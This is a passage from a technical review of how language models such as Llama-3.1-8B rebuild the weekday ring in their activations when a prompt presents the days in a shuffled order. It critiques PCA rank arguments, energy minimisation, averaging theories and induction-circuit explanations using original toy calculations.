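Park and colleagues also tracked which order the model's predictions followed. They computed the graph-tracing score twice, once for the shuffled ring and once for the calendar.

If no link in the shuffle joins calendar neighbours, the two scores count different days. With steps of three days, the calendar score after "Monday" is the total probability of Tuesday and Sunday, and the shuffled score is the total probability of Thursday and Friday. A model that gave all seven days equal probability would score 2/7, or about 0.29, on both.

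Park and colleagues tracked the model's scores for calendar and new-order predictions over up to 800 examples. At first the model predicted calendar neighbours. Its calendar score dropped very quickly once the examples contradicted the familiar order. Calendar predictions then declined slowly as predictions that followed the new order replaced them.

The model thus seems to have mostly stopped relying on calendar order before it fully adopted the new order. The first step requires less information, because a few pairs such as "Monday Thursday" are enough to show that calendar order predicts the next word poorly. To predict well, the model also needs information about each day's two new neighbours.

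As in any graph-tracing prompt, it could find them by copying from earlier pairs. Park and colleagues worked out how well a model would do if it made valid predictions for every word it had already seen and failed on every other word. With *n* words and *l* randomly chosen examples, the expected score is

1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*l*.

For seven days, this score reaches 95% after 20 examples, or 94% after 30 if the model has to see a day twice before it can predict a neighbour. Park and colleagues compared such curves with the model's scores on a ring of 50 words and a grid of 25. Neither version matched, because the model improved slowly at first and then faster. They report no comparison for the days, where copying would be easiest, so high accuracy on the shuffled days isn't evidence that the model used the new ring.

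The calendar predictions decline slowly. After 100 pairs, the prompt has shown each of the seven links about 14 times on average, which is plenty for copying. On a ring of ten words without a familiar order, Park and colleagues found that accuracy began to rise steeply after about 13 examples. The calendar predictions persist well beyond that point, which suggests that what the model learned in training continues to compete with what it reads. The published description doesn't give the exact length at which these predictions become negligible.

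The plots and the scores indicate that a model's output can follow the new order while the calendar ring still has the most variance. The components are ranked by how far apart they place the days at layer 21. The eleven layers after that can respond strongly to a small difference and not at all to a large one. The evidence would be stronger if both measurements came from the same prompts. Park and colleagues don't state how long the prompts behind the two weekday plots were, and their energy curve stops before most of the change in predictions could have happened. The data therefore don't show whether the new ring forms before the predictions change, as it did for the other words, or afterwards.

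### "Override" and "unable to dominate"

An earlier version of the work describes the result more strongly. In the abstract of the workshop paper *Structured In-Context Task Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2024) wrote that examples in the prompt can "override semantic priors" (what the model learned about the words in training) through a representation in dimensions other than those the prior uses. The 2025 paper describes the new structure as present but "unable to dominate the pretrained structure".

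The two descriptions are compatible, because a new ring in separate dimensions leaves the old one in place. But readers could take "override" to mean that the calendar ring had disappeared. In the 2025 paper, Park and colleagues still use the word for the model's predictions, where it fits better because the new order did replace the calendar order. For the representations of the days, "added to" would be more accurate than "overrode".

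Even the more cautious wording generalises from little evidence. Park and colleagues tested only one set of words with a strong familiar order, the days of the week, and they show results for one shuffle in one model. Their results for four other models, including two from Google's Gemma family, come from words without such an order. Their interventions on principal components also used such words, so this experiment does not show that the weekday ring in components three and four affects the answers.

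Later work has not filled these gaps. In 2026, the blogger jackransome reproduced the main result in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, but with random words instead of weekdays. A repeat with weekdays could use several shuffles, including irregular ones that don't match a harmonic of the weekly cycle, and report the variance of each component before and after the model reads the examples.

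## What the rank of a principal component can show

Park and colleagues conclude from the order of the components that the new structure is present in the representations of the days but doesn't dominate them. This implies that the prompt created the ring in the third and fourth components, and suggests that this ring matters less than the calendar ring in the first and second. A component's rank can't establish either claim, because it only reflects how spread out the days are along that direction compared with the others. A ring can also appear in the third and fourth components without the prompt causing it.

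### A model with two rings

Suppose that the centroids contain a calendar ring and a new ring in separate directions. Number the days *j* = 0 (Monday) to 6 (Sunday), and let *s*(*j*) be the place of day *j* on the new ring, also from 0 to 6. After subtracting the mean, the centroid of day *j* is

*h*(*j*) = *a*[cos(2π*j*/7) *u*₁ + sin(2π*j*/7) *u*₂] + *b*[cos(2π*s*(*j*)/7) *v*₁ + sin(2π*s*(*j*)/7) *v*₂].

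Here *u*₁, *u*₂, *v*₁ and *v*₂ are four mutually perpendicular directions, *a* is the radius of the calendar ring and *b* is the radius of the new one. This model and the numbers calculated from it below are original to this reference.

The squares of the seven cosines add up to 3.5, and so do the squares of the sines. The variance is therefore 3.5*a*²/6 along each calendar direction and 3.5*b*²/6 along each new direction. If the two rings don't interfere, PCA returns them as two pairs of components, with the larger ring first. The calendar ring ranks first whether *a* is 5% larger than *b*, which gives it 52% of the variance, or ten times as large, which gives it 99%.

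The ranking can also make a gradual change look sudden. If the new ring grows slowly as the prompt gets longer, the two pairs of components swap ranks when *b* overtakes *a*. A plot of the two leading components would then jump from one order to the other, even though the activations had barely changed.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that PCA plots can mislead, but they defend theirs with a theorem. Under the theorem, if the centroids minimise the Dirichlet energy of a graph while keeping a minimum spread along several directions, the leading components reproduce the graph's *spectral embedding*, a standard way of drawing it. For words without a familiar order, the first two components matched the spectral embedding well for a ring (cosine similarities of 0.94 and 0.93) and a square grid (0.95 for both), but less well for a hexagonal grid (about 0.75).

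For the days, the theorem would put the new ring in the first two principal components, so it does not support the claim that a ring appears in components three and four.

### When the two rings separate

PCA can mix the two orders even when their rings lie in directions at right angles, because principal components must be uncorrelated across the seven days. If the days with high values along *u*₁ also tend to have high values along *v*₁, some direction between the two has more variance than either, and PCA will return that direction instead.

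The rings separate cleanly only if neither wave of the calendar ring is correlated with either wave of the new ring. This gives four conditions on products of sines and cosines, which combine into two:

Σⱼ exp(2πi(*s*(*j*) + *j*)/7) = 0 and Σⱼ exp(2πi(*s*(*j*) − *j*)/7) = 0.

The point exp(2πi*k*/7) lies *k* sevenths of the way round the unit circle. Because 7 is prime, seven such points add up to zero only if each of the seven positions occurs exactly once. So when divided by 7, *s*(*j*) + *j* must leave a different remainder for each day, and so must *s*(*j*) − *j*.

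The table covers two orders. The star order moves forward three days at a time: Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Tuesday, Friday. The irregular order is Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Tuesday, Friday, Wednesday, Saturday.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day number *j* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Star: place *s* | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
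| Star: remainder of *s* + *j* | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Star: remainder of *s* − *j* | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Irregular: place *s* | 0 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Irregular: remainder of *s* + *j* | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Irregular: remainder of *s* − *j* | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The star passes both tests and the irregular order fails both. Only two rings pass. The condition is the same as in a chess puzzle where seven queens must stand on a seven-by-seven board, with opposite edges joined, without attacking each other. The puzzle has 28 solutions, and each suitable ring accounts for 14 of them because it can start on any of seven days and run in either direction.

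Of the 360 possible rings, only two do not blend with the calendar at all. Both are regular stars, one with steps of two days and the other with steps of three, and both are among the 23 rings that place no calendar neighbours side by side.

How much they blend depends on the radii. The next table applies the model to the same two orders, and its last two columns give the share of the variation along the components that the named ring's pattern accounts for.

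| Order | Calendar radius to new radius | Variance in components 1 and 2 | Calendar pattern in components 1 and 2 | New pattern in components 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 to 1 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Star | 1.05 to 1 | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Irregular | 2 to 1 | 82% | 99% | 89% |
| Irregular | 1.05 to 1 | 62% | 72% | 49% |

When the calendar ring is twice as large as the other, it stays almost perfect even with the irregular order, and nearly all the distortion falls on the smaller ring. When the rings are almost equal, neither pair of components shows one order cleanly. So if Park and colleagues used an irregular order, their two clean rings would mean that the calendar ring was considerably larger, whereas if they used a star, the model predicts clean rings for almost any ratio of sizes.

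Random variation in the centroids sets some limit even for a star. Karkada and colleagues use the Davis–Kahan theorem to explain why the circle of months survives changes to the word counts. Under this theorem, components change little when a disturbance is small compared with the gaps between their variances. By the same reasoning, slight noise in the centroids would mix two rings with nearly equal variances. The clean plots for the days therefore suggest a gap larger than the noise, but the size of the noise is also unknown.

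### A ring that needs no learning

The star with steps of three days has the same pattern as the calendar's second harmonic, which may already occupy components three and four. If it does, a researcher who plotted those components and connected Monday to Thursday, Thursday to Sunday and so on would see a ring even without giving the model a new order.

In the earlier illustration, the second harmonic had 25% of the variance and the main ring had 58%. The harmonic's radius would then be about two thirds of the main ring's, which is easily large enough to see. Nobody has published the corresponding figure for the days at layer 21 of Llama-3.1-8B, so the harmonic there could be much weaker.

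Similar waves occur outside language. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of networks trained on arithmetic and nuclear physics, summarises Shinn's work on "phantom oscillations", which are sine waves that PCA produces from data that don't oscillate, for instance because the data vary smoothly over time or space. Each component has its own frequency, and the lower frequencies have more variance. The study treats a pattern as informative only when it differs from what such an effect would produce. A ring of days in components three and four doesn't meet that criterion if its order is the three-step star.

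If the prompt does add a ring in this order, PCA can't separate it from the harmonic. Suppose the harmonic has radius *c* and the learned ring has radius *b*, in orthogonal directions. Both arrange the days in the same pattern, so PCA merges them into one pair of components with radius √(*c*² + *b*²). The published plot is therefore consistent with a large harmonic alone, a large learned ring alone, or a combination of the two.

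Any new ring must be a mixture of the harmonics, because together they account for every possible pattern in seven centroids. The irregular order in the tables is 7% first harmonic, 28% second and 65% third. The second harmonic alone wouldn't show a ring in this order, because the lines joining consecutive centroids would cross the middle of the plot. If Park and colleagues used an order like this one, the rival explanation mostly fails.

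### Does the falling energy settle the matter?

The falling Dirichlet energy in the third and fourth components rules out the simplest version of the rival explanation, in which the second harmonic is fully visible from the first pair of words and never changes.

However, we wouldn't expect a growing ring to make the energy fall. For the three-step star, a perfect ring of radius *r* in the new order has an energy of 5.3*r*², counting each link once, so merely adding a learned ring to a harmonic that was already visible would raise the energy.

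For the energy to fall, either the days must move closer together in these components or their arrangement must change. A random arrangement with the same variance has an energy of about 16.3*r*² on average, roughly three times that of the ring. So the energy could fall by about two thirds if the third and fourth components contained a disordered arrangement at first and the new order later. Learning would produce this change, but so would a harmonic that was present all along and was hidden at first by the noise in short averages.

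Dividing the energy by the variance would remove the effect of a shrinking ring, but it wouldn't distinguish these two possibilities, since the ratio falls in both.

Other results suggest that the model learned the ring from the prompt. Rings also appeared for words with no familiar order, where no calendar harmonic could have produced them, and the model's predictions for the days came to follow the new order. It would be a little surprising if only the days' activations showed no trace of that order. A learned ring is therefore plausible, but the published plot can't show how much of the ring came from the prompt.

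Several controls would settle this, and none of them is difficult:

- **A baseline without the new order.** The equally long prompts of randomly paired days that would reveal the effect of averaging would also serve here. A single sentence per day would be simpler, but it would differ in length as well as content. If the baseline already shows the ring, only the increase in its variance can come from the new order.
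- **Many shuffles.** The harmonics always show the same orders, whereas a learned ring should follow whichever order the prompt gives.
- **Fixed directions.** A researcher can find the directions of the second harmonic in the baseline and remove them from the centroids of the main experiment. A ring that remains is in new directions. If no ring remains, the result is ambiguous, because the model could have written the new order into the old directions.

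The choice of shuffle matters most, because the two explanations predict different plots for some orders.

| Order in the prompt | Components 3 and 4 if only harmonics are present | Components 3 and 4 if the model adds a large enough ring |
|---|---|---|
| Star with steps of three days | A ring in the new order | A ring in the new order |
| Star with steps of two days | Lines that cross the middle | A ring in the new order |
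| Irregular order | Lines that cross the middle | A somewhat distorted ring in the new order |

The star with steps of two days separates from the calendar ring just as cleanly, but it is the better test because its pattern is the third harmonic, which should lie in components five and six. It would appear in components three and four only if the prompt raised its variance above that of the second harmonic.

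### What else varies in the sample

Principal components depend on the set of points analyzed, so adding other points can change a ring's rank even when the ring itself hasn't changed. For example, Gupta and colleagues combined 22 clock times with the seven days in sentences of the form "It was [time] on [day]" and ran PCA on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the day's token. The first component mostly reflected clock time, with differences between hours making up 99% of the variance along it. The weekday ring was in the second and third components.

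Clock time had displaced the ring from the first two components, although the two were almost unrelated. The main clock-time direction was 88° from the plane of the ring, and 99.8% of the variation among the hours lay outside that plane. Every day appeared with the same 22 times, so averaging over the times would leave seven centroids that didn't differ in clock time, and the ring would probably return to the first two components. A researcher could describe the calendar as either the main structure or a secondary one, depending on whether she averaged before or after running PCA.

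The first component can reflect a detail of spelling. Karkada and colleagues found that the first component of Gemma 2 2B's activations for US states mainly distinguished names made up of two tokens, such as West Virginia and New York. They left this component out of their plots because it had nothing to do with geography. When they computed components for word embeddings of the months, they had to exclude "May" because its other meaning distorted the result. Each word has even more influence in a set of seven days than in a set of twelve months.

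This also casts doubt on the link between a low rank and a conflict with pretraining. In Llama-3.2-1B, the ring of unrelated words appeared in the second and third components rather than the first, even though the words had no familiar order to conflict with it. Park and colleagues don't identify what the first component represents.

### Variance and importance

Even if the new ring is real and has smaller variance, that does not show that it matters less to the model. *Representation biases* argues that many common methods treat, without justification, the variance of a signal as a measure of its importance.

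Its main example, the network with one easy and one hard feature, is useful because both features have the same role. The network gives a yes-or-no answer for each, and both answers are read from the same layer in the same way. The easy feature has more variance partly because the network learns it first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, which suggests that variance depends partly on the order of learning. Features that are more common in the training data also have more variance.

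The calendar order was learned first and is extremely common in text, so we might expect it to have a large variance regardless of how the model uses it in a given prompt. The comparison is imperfect because both features in the example were learned by changing the network's parameters, whereas the shuffled order exists only in the activations.

But the network in the same example has only two outputs, so at most two dimensions of that layer can affect its answers. *Representation biases* points out that many components are noise, and that ignoring variance altogether would introduce its own bias. A ring in components three and four could be essential to the model's answers or irrelevant to them.

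*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) gives more direct evidence that small components matter collectively. Salfati projected GPT-2's activations in the middle of the network onto their leading components and measured the perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model's prediction is spread across at each step. With all 768 dimensions, the perplexity was 47.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
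|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 | 100% | 47 |

Components that together accounted for a thousandth of the variance made the difference between a perplexity of 145 and one of 47. The experiment removed hundreds of them at once, so it doesn't show that any one of them is important.

Salfati's explanation is also less convincing than the measurement. He defines importance as variance multiplied by sensitivity, which is how strongly the output reacts to a small push in a given direction. He reports that sensitivity is about the same in every direction. By his formula, importance would then be concentrated in the high-variance components, as variance is, which contradicts his conclusion that importance is spread broadly.

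The weekday circle shows that a conspicuous structure can have a limited role, since Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about days by ordinary addition. Feucht and colleagues traced this addition to 28 neurons at layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. These neurons write to circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than a seven-day week.

Their search for the weekday circle at the last token also depended on rank. It covered only the top five components, so it would have missed a circle in lower ones. But the evidence for addition comes from the patching experiments, not from this search.

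### Learning along strong and weak directions

Variance could still matter by making some distinctions easier to learn from a prompt. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, using labels taken from the models' own activations.

Xiong and colleagues ran PCA on the activations for a collection of sentences, chose one component and labelled each sentence 1 or 0 according to which side of the component's average it fell on. A model then read up to 500 sentences with their labels and had to predict each new sentence's label from the ones before it. The prompt described the label as a "neural activation score" and gave no hint of what determined it. They repeated this for components ranging from the 1st to the 512th, at five layers of eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

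The models learned labels based on components 1, 2, 4 and 8 much faster and more accurately than labels based on components 32, 128 and 512. The final-layer activations of the two groups of sentences also moved apart with more examples when the labels came from the leading components, but hardly separated even after hundreds of examples when they came from the lower ones.

The models may have failed on the lowest components because there was almost nothing to learn, and not because those directions were weak. Xiong and colleagues note that these low-variance components approach the level of noise, so a sentence's side on component 512 may not correspond to anything consistent in its wording. The failure therefore may not be evidence that the structure learned in training limits what a prompt can teach, even though it appears to be.

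The result is also weak evidence against a ring in the third and fourth components. Ranks aren't comparable between a large collection of sentences, which varies in hundreds of directions, and seven centroids, which vary in six. Even if they were comparable, component 4 was among those the models learned easily. The task was also different, because the models had to find a distinction already present in their activations, whereas most shuffles of the days require a new arrangement.

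The three-step star may be an exception, because the second harmonic already places its neighbours close together. If the finding carries over to the days, a model should learn this star from fewer examples than an irregular order. Comparing the two would also help test the harmonic explanation and would require only the model's predictions.

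## How reading examples writes a new order into the representations

If examples in a prompt do add a ring in the new order to the days' activations, any of three proposed explanations might account for it. The model may arrange words to minimise an energy, its attention layers may repeatedly average each word with its neighbours, or the ring may be a side effect of attention heads that copy words from one position to the next. All three explanations come mainly from work on words without a familiar order. The days are a harder test because each explanation also has implications for the calendar ring.

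### Minimising the energy

If the model arranges words to minimise the Dirichlet energy, as Park and colleagues hypothesise, their theorem determines which patterns the principal components should show.

Put the centroids in a matrix *H* with one row per word. Any such matrix is a sum of patterns *u*ₖ. Each pattern assigns one number to every word and has a strength σₖ, its singular value. To exclude the trivial minimum, in which all the words have the same representation, the theorem requires σₖ to be at least εₖ, for fixed positive numbers ε₁ > ε₂ > … > εₛ. The lowest-energy matrix that satisfies this has the graph's spectral embedding as its principal components.

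The proof starts by splitting the energy into one term per pattern:

*E*(*H*) = Σₖ σₖ² *E*(*u*ₖ).

No term can be negative, so the sum is smallest when every σₖ equals its lower limit, εₖ. The patterns must be at right angles to each other, and the sum is smallest when the strongest pattern has the lowest energy, the next strongest has the next lowest, and so on. The lowest-energy pattern gives every word the same number. PCA removes it by subtracting the mean, so the first principal component is the pattern with the second-lowest energy. On a ring, the patterns with the second- and third-lowest energies are a sine and a cosine that complete one cycle around the ring.

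The weekday centroids as a whole don't minimise the energy, because the calendar ring has the most variance. Suppose, as an invented example, that the calendar's three harmonics have radii of 3, 1.5 and 1, and the shuffle is a star. A ring of radius *r* whose linked days are an angle θ apart has an energy of 14*r*²(1 − cos θ), counting each link once. The lowest possible total with these radii is 113, when the new ring has the largest radius and the roughest pattern has the smallest. With the calendar ring largest, the total is 219 for a star with steps of two days and 268 for steps of three.

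A weaker version of the hypothesis fits better. If pretraining holds the calendar ring in place and the model minimises the energy only in the remaining directions, the same proof puts the new ring of either star in components three and four. But this version assumes that the calendar ring stays fixed, and doesn't explain why it should when "apple" and "orange" moved to opposite sides of their new ring.

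Park and colleagues also use the energy to suggest why accuracy rises suddenly. Until the examples connect all the words into one network, the model can reach zero energy by placing each separate cluster of words at its own point, and the leading components then show only which cluster a word belongs to. They loosely compare this change to percolation, in which a large connected cluster suddenly appears as links are added to a network. For seven days on a ring, any six of the seven links connect all the days. It takes about 11 random pairs on average, or 22 tokens, to include six different links, which is within the range where they plotted the weekday energies. A clear new ring after only a few pairs would therefore count against this explanation.

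Even for unrelated words, energy doesn't always fall steadily. Lepori and colleagues found that, for some combinations of model and graph, the representations came to fit the graph early in the prompt and then fit it less well as the prompt continued.

### Repeated averaging over neighbours

Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, argue that the falling energy is a consequence, not a cause. They object that the hypothesis doesn't explain why a model would minimise the energy, or why the energy stops falling well above zero when zero-energy arrangements are easy to find.

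They propose a process called *double convergence*. Within one layer, the activations of a word settle towards a single vector as the prompt gets longer, and the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k* at position *k*. From one layer to the next, these vectors change because attention averages them. Yang and colleagues assume that the attention from any word is a mixture of four kinds, which gives the update

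new vector = ρ_A · own vector + ρ_B · average of neighbours + ρ_O · average of all words + ρ_T · first token.

The weights ρ add up to 1. The last two terms are the same for every word, so PCA removes them when it subtracts the mean. The remaining terms blend each word with its neighbours in the graph, and repeating this works like repeatedly blurring a picture. Patterns that change a lot between neighbours cancel out, leaving the smoother ones. Yang and colleagues prove that the rough patterns become negligible relative to the smooth ones as first the prompt length and then the number of layers goes to infinity.

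Their measurements on Llama-3.1-8B support parts of this. The predicted patterns closely match the first two components for a grid, including the compressed outer squares. In the theory, this compression occurs because frequent words have more weight in each average. From layer to layer, the total energy falls while the energy in the smoothest patterns rises, which we would not expect from simple energy minimisation. Over 72% of the attention goes to earlier occurrences of the same word, to its neighbours or to the first token. This is weaker support than the figure suggests, because attention spread evenly over the words of a 4×4 grid would already put a little over a quarter on the word and its neighbours, and attention to the first token does not help form the grid.

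Yang and colleagues use the same process to explain how context suppresses the meaning a word had in training. They treat that meaning as a combination of smooth and rough patterns on the new graph. Averaging removes the rough patterns and the parts of the meaning they carried.

For the days, this implies that the calendar ring should fade. The ring is the smoothest possible pattern on the calendar, but it is rough on a star, where neighbours lie far apart on the ring. On a star with steps of *s* days, averaging over neighbours once multiplies harmonic *k* by cos(2π*ks*/7). The table lists these factors.

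| Harmonic | Steps of two days | Steps of three days |
|---|---|---|
| First (calendar ring) | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| Second | −0.90 | 0.62 (new ring) |
| Third | 0.62 (new ring) | −0.22 |

Multiplying by a negative number moves each day to the opposite side of the ring but keeps the ring's order. Because −0.90 is larger in magnitude than 0.62, repeated averaging over the three-day star would preserve the calendar ring better than the new one if attention went only to neighbours. Averaging preserves the new ring better only if ρ_A is more than about 14% of ρ_B.

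In a real transformer, the *residual connections*, which add each layer's output to the residual stream, easily meet this condition. The main theorem leaves them out, but Yang and colleagues show in an appendix that including them adds 1 to ρ_A. They note that this slows convergence but doesn't prevent it, as long as the smooth and rough patterns differ enough.

Slower convergence makes no difference with infinitely many layers, but it could make a large difference at layer 21, where Park and colleagues measured the days. Suppose ρ_A and ρ_B are both 0.1, the shuffle has steps of two days, and the calendar ring starts out three times as large as the third harmonic. Without residual connections, the new ring grows by a factor of 2.09 per layer relative to the calendar ring and overtakes it after two layers. With residual connections, the factor is 1.08 and the new ring needs 15 layers. If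 ρ_B is 0.05 instead, it needs 29 layers, so the calendar ring is still larger at layer 21.

Residual connections and finite depth together can therefore explain why the calendar ring persists. This explanation works less easily for steps of three days, where the new ring starts at half the calendar ring's size and gains faster. The calendar ring would then lead at layer 21 only if ρ_B were below about 0.024.

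The theorem also assumes that operations applied to each position separately, such as the MLPs, neither greatly strengthen the rough patterns nor greatly weaken the smooth ones. Yang and colleagues prove that invertible linear maps have bounded effects on these patterns, but an MLP is not linear. It could detect "Monday" and write Monday's usual calendar position back into the residual stream, restoring at every layer what attention had blurred. Nobody has tested whether this happens for the days of the week.

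### Circuits that copy the next word

The third explanation comes from Andy Arditi's 2026 blog post, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. It attributes the model's correct predictions to a simpler, well-known copying mechanism and the geometry to one of that mechanism's side effects.

An *induction circuit* uses two types of attention head. A *previous-token head* copies information about each word into the position after it. An *induction head*, in a later layer, attends to positions where this copied information matches the current word and copies the word there into the prediction. If the prompt contains "Monday Thursday", the previous-token head stores information about "Monday" at the position of "Thursday". When "Monday" appears again, the induction head attends to that position and raises the probability that "Thursday" comes next.

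In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) trained small transformers to copy repeated segments. A network with two attention layers learned the copying rule. It abruptly became able to copy unfamiliar sequences at the same time as the directions the first layer writes to came to match those the second layer reads from. A network with one layer never learned the rule. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), a trained network calculated how often each state had followed the current one earlier in the context, relative to the others. A circuit of this kind can therefore divide its probability between Thursday and Friday if both have followed Monday.

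To test whether Llama-3.1-8B relies on such circuits, Arditi ablated selected heads during the grid task by setting their outputs to zero. He found the heads with a procedure from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). The model reads a sequence of 32 random tokens twice in a row. Each of its 1,024 heads gets one score for attention to the previous position and another for attention to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence.

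| Heads removed | Accuracy on the grid |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Guessing evenly among the 16 words would score about 0.19. Accuracy was lower without the induction heads but still rose as the prompt got longer. It stopped rising without the previous-token heads.

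The grid was still visible in the first two components after Arditi removed the top 32 induction heads, but it lost its shape when he removed the top 32 previous-token heads. This comparison was made by eye from plots, and he shows no plot for the random heads. Previous-token heads also supply information to many later parts of the model, so removing them could have disrupted the grid by damaging the model more generally.

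The result still fits poorly with Yang and colleagues' proof, which requires attention to be spread over all of a word's neighbours in proportion to how often they occur. Induction heads come close to this, but the grid remained without the strongest of them. A previous-token head puts nearly all its attention on the one neighbour immediately before, so it doesn't meet the condition however long the prompt is. The averaging could still happen when the researcher calculates the centroids, rather than in the attention layer.

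Some experiments suggest that models do more than copy pairs. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-27B a walk on a 6×6 grid followed by a new five-word walk. In one condition, the five words had already appeared in the same order near the start of the prompt. This barely changed the scores the model gave to valid neighbours (a difference of 0.1 standard deviations), and they conclude that the model wasn't relying only on copying.

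However, an induction circuit of the kind Arditi describes copies pairs. A 6×6 grid has 60 links, so a walk of 1,024 words crosses each one about 17 times. Hosseini and colleagues made sure that the new walk contained no familiar run of four words, but its individual pairs would have been familiar. One more example of each pair should make little difference to a model that copies pairs, so the experiment is better evidence against copying longer sequences than against copying pairs.

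### From copied words to a grid

Arditi proposes that the side effect is *neighbour mixing*. A previous-token head adds some information about the previous word to the current word's activation. In a walk, the previous word is always a neighbour. Over many occurrences, each neighbour precedes the word about equally often, so the word's centroid ends up as its own vector plus an average of its neighbours.

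The same mechanism is consistent with the uniform shift that Gupta and colleagues found when all seven days followed the same text. A previous-token head would have copied the same word into each day, moving the whole ring without changing its shape. In a walk, each day has its own typical predecessors, so the head copies different words into different days, which can rearrange them.

Arditi's toy model tests whether mixing is enough to make a grid. He gave each of the 16 words a random vector with 4,096 dimensions and replaced it once with

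*e*ᵢ + (average of *e*ⱼ over the neighbours *j* of word *i*).

PCA of the original vectors showed a shapeless cloud, but after one round of mixing it showed a clear 4×4 grid. Random vectors in so many dimensions are almost equally far apart, so no pattern among them starts out much stronger than the others. Mixing then nearly doubles the smoothest patterns and nearly cancels the roughest.

jackransome also looked for mixing in the model's individual activations. When "math" followed "plane" in the walk, its activation tended to lie between the centroids of "plane" and "math", and when it followed "egg", between those of "egg" and "math". In a separate test, he rearranged the same 16 words on the grid, and the plane containing the grid then pointed in a very different direction. Mixing explains this, since a word's new neighbours add different vectors to it. But he also found that removing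 the grid's directions lowers accuracy, so the geometry may be more than a by-product.

### Mixing applied to the calendar ring

The representations of the days of the week start out arranged in a ring, unlike the toy model's vectors, which start out random. The following calculation, which is original to this reference, applies the toy model's rule to the days.

Take a star with steps of *s* days, so that the neighbours of day *j* are *j* + *s* and *j* − *s*. Averaging over them multiplies harmonic *k* by cos(2π*ks*/7), as in the earlier table. The day also keeps its own vector, so mixing multiplies the harmonic by

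1 + *w* cos(2π*ks*/7),

where *w* is the mixing weight. In Arditi's toy model, *w* is 1.

For the weekday prompts, which consist of random pairs, ½ is a better choice because only half of the copies carry information about the new order. The second word of each pair follows one of its neighbours, but the first word follows whatever ended the previous pair. Over many pairs, these unrelated preceding words average out to the same vector for every day, and PCA removes that vector.

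The table uses the same invented starting radii as before.

| Shuffle and mixing weight | First harmonic (calendar ring) | Second harmonic | Third harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mixing | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Steps of two, weight 1 | 2.33 | 0.15 | 1.62 (new ring) |
| Steps of two, weight ½ | 2.67 | 0.82 | 1.31 (new ring) |
| Steps of three, weight 1 | 0.30 | 2.43 (new ring) | 0.78 |
| Steps of three, weight ½ | 1.65 | 1.97 (new ring) | 0.89 |

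With steps of two days, one round of mixing reproduces the published picture. The calendar ring stays in the first two components, and the new ring moves up from the fifth and sixth to the third and fourth. With steps of three, the new ring moves into the first two components, even though the days, the starting ring and the mechanism are the same. The calendar ring's lead therefore depends on the shuffle as well as on how strongly the model learned the calendar.

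With steps of two, any weight between about 0.25 and 1.55 gives the published ranking, while steps of three give it only with a weight below about 0.41. If the shuffle used steps of three, as its only public description suggests, and mixing is the mechanism, the mixing must have been fairly weak. Different starting radii would change these limits.

The fall in energy that Park and colleagues report also fits steps of two better than steps of three, provided that they recalculated the components at each prompt length and that the fall isn't just noise averaging out. With steps of two, the third and fourth components contain the second harmonic before mixing, with an energy of 60, and the new ring at a weight of ½, with an energy of 9. With steps of three and a weight of ¼, they contain the second harmonic throughout, and its energy rises from 12 to 16 because the ring grows.

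For words that start with three equally large harmonics, as random vectors approximately do, the new ring leads at any positive weight up to 1. Mixing therefore explains why the days differ from unrelated words, without a special mechanism to protect the calendar. Adding rounds can also change which ring leads. With steps of two and a weight of ½, the calendar ring still leads after two rounds, by 2.37 to 1.72, but the new ring leads after three, by 2.26 to 2.11. This is a simpler form of the finite-depth effect from the averaging theory.

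Mixing examples of two new orders can also put them into separate components. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) alternated between walks on a grid and walks on a ring that used the same 16 words. When the context contained equal amounts of each, they found both structures in perpendicular sets of directions in Llama-3.1-8B. They argue that copying local transitions would have produced a single blend, so the model must also infer the overall structure.

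But a blend can look like two structures once PCA has separated it. Suppose half the examples come from the star with steps of two and half from the star with steps of three, and the words start with random vectors. At a weight of 1, a single average over all the neighbours multiplies the first, second and third harmonics by 0.44, 0.86 and 1.20. The third harmonic, the two-step ring, takes the first two principal components, and the second harmonic, the three-step ring, takes the next two. Both rings therefore appear, in perpendicular planes, even though the average combined the neighbours from both graphs without distinguishing between them.

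Another result from Kowalyshyn and colleagues counts against their interpretation. Their normalised energy, which should fall as the fit improves, rose from 0.785 at 200 tokens to 0.828 at 1,400, while the ring became easier to see in the plot.

### Where the copies land

The toy model adds the previous word's vector unchanged. Arditi lists this as a major simplification, because a real attention head first passes the vector through a matrix that keeps only a small part of it. In Llama-3.1-8B, one head can write to at most 128 of the 4,096 dimensions. The copy may also end up in different directions from the original.

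If the mark for "the previous word was Monday" were identical to the representation of "Monday" itself, an induction head that matches on the mark would also match every earlier "Monday", so it helps to represent the two differently. Song and colleagues found that the directions the earlier head writes to match those the later head reads from. The copied information therefore has to be in the directions the later head reads, which need not be the ones that represent the word's own identity.

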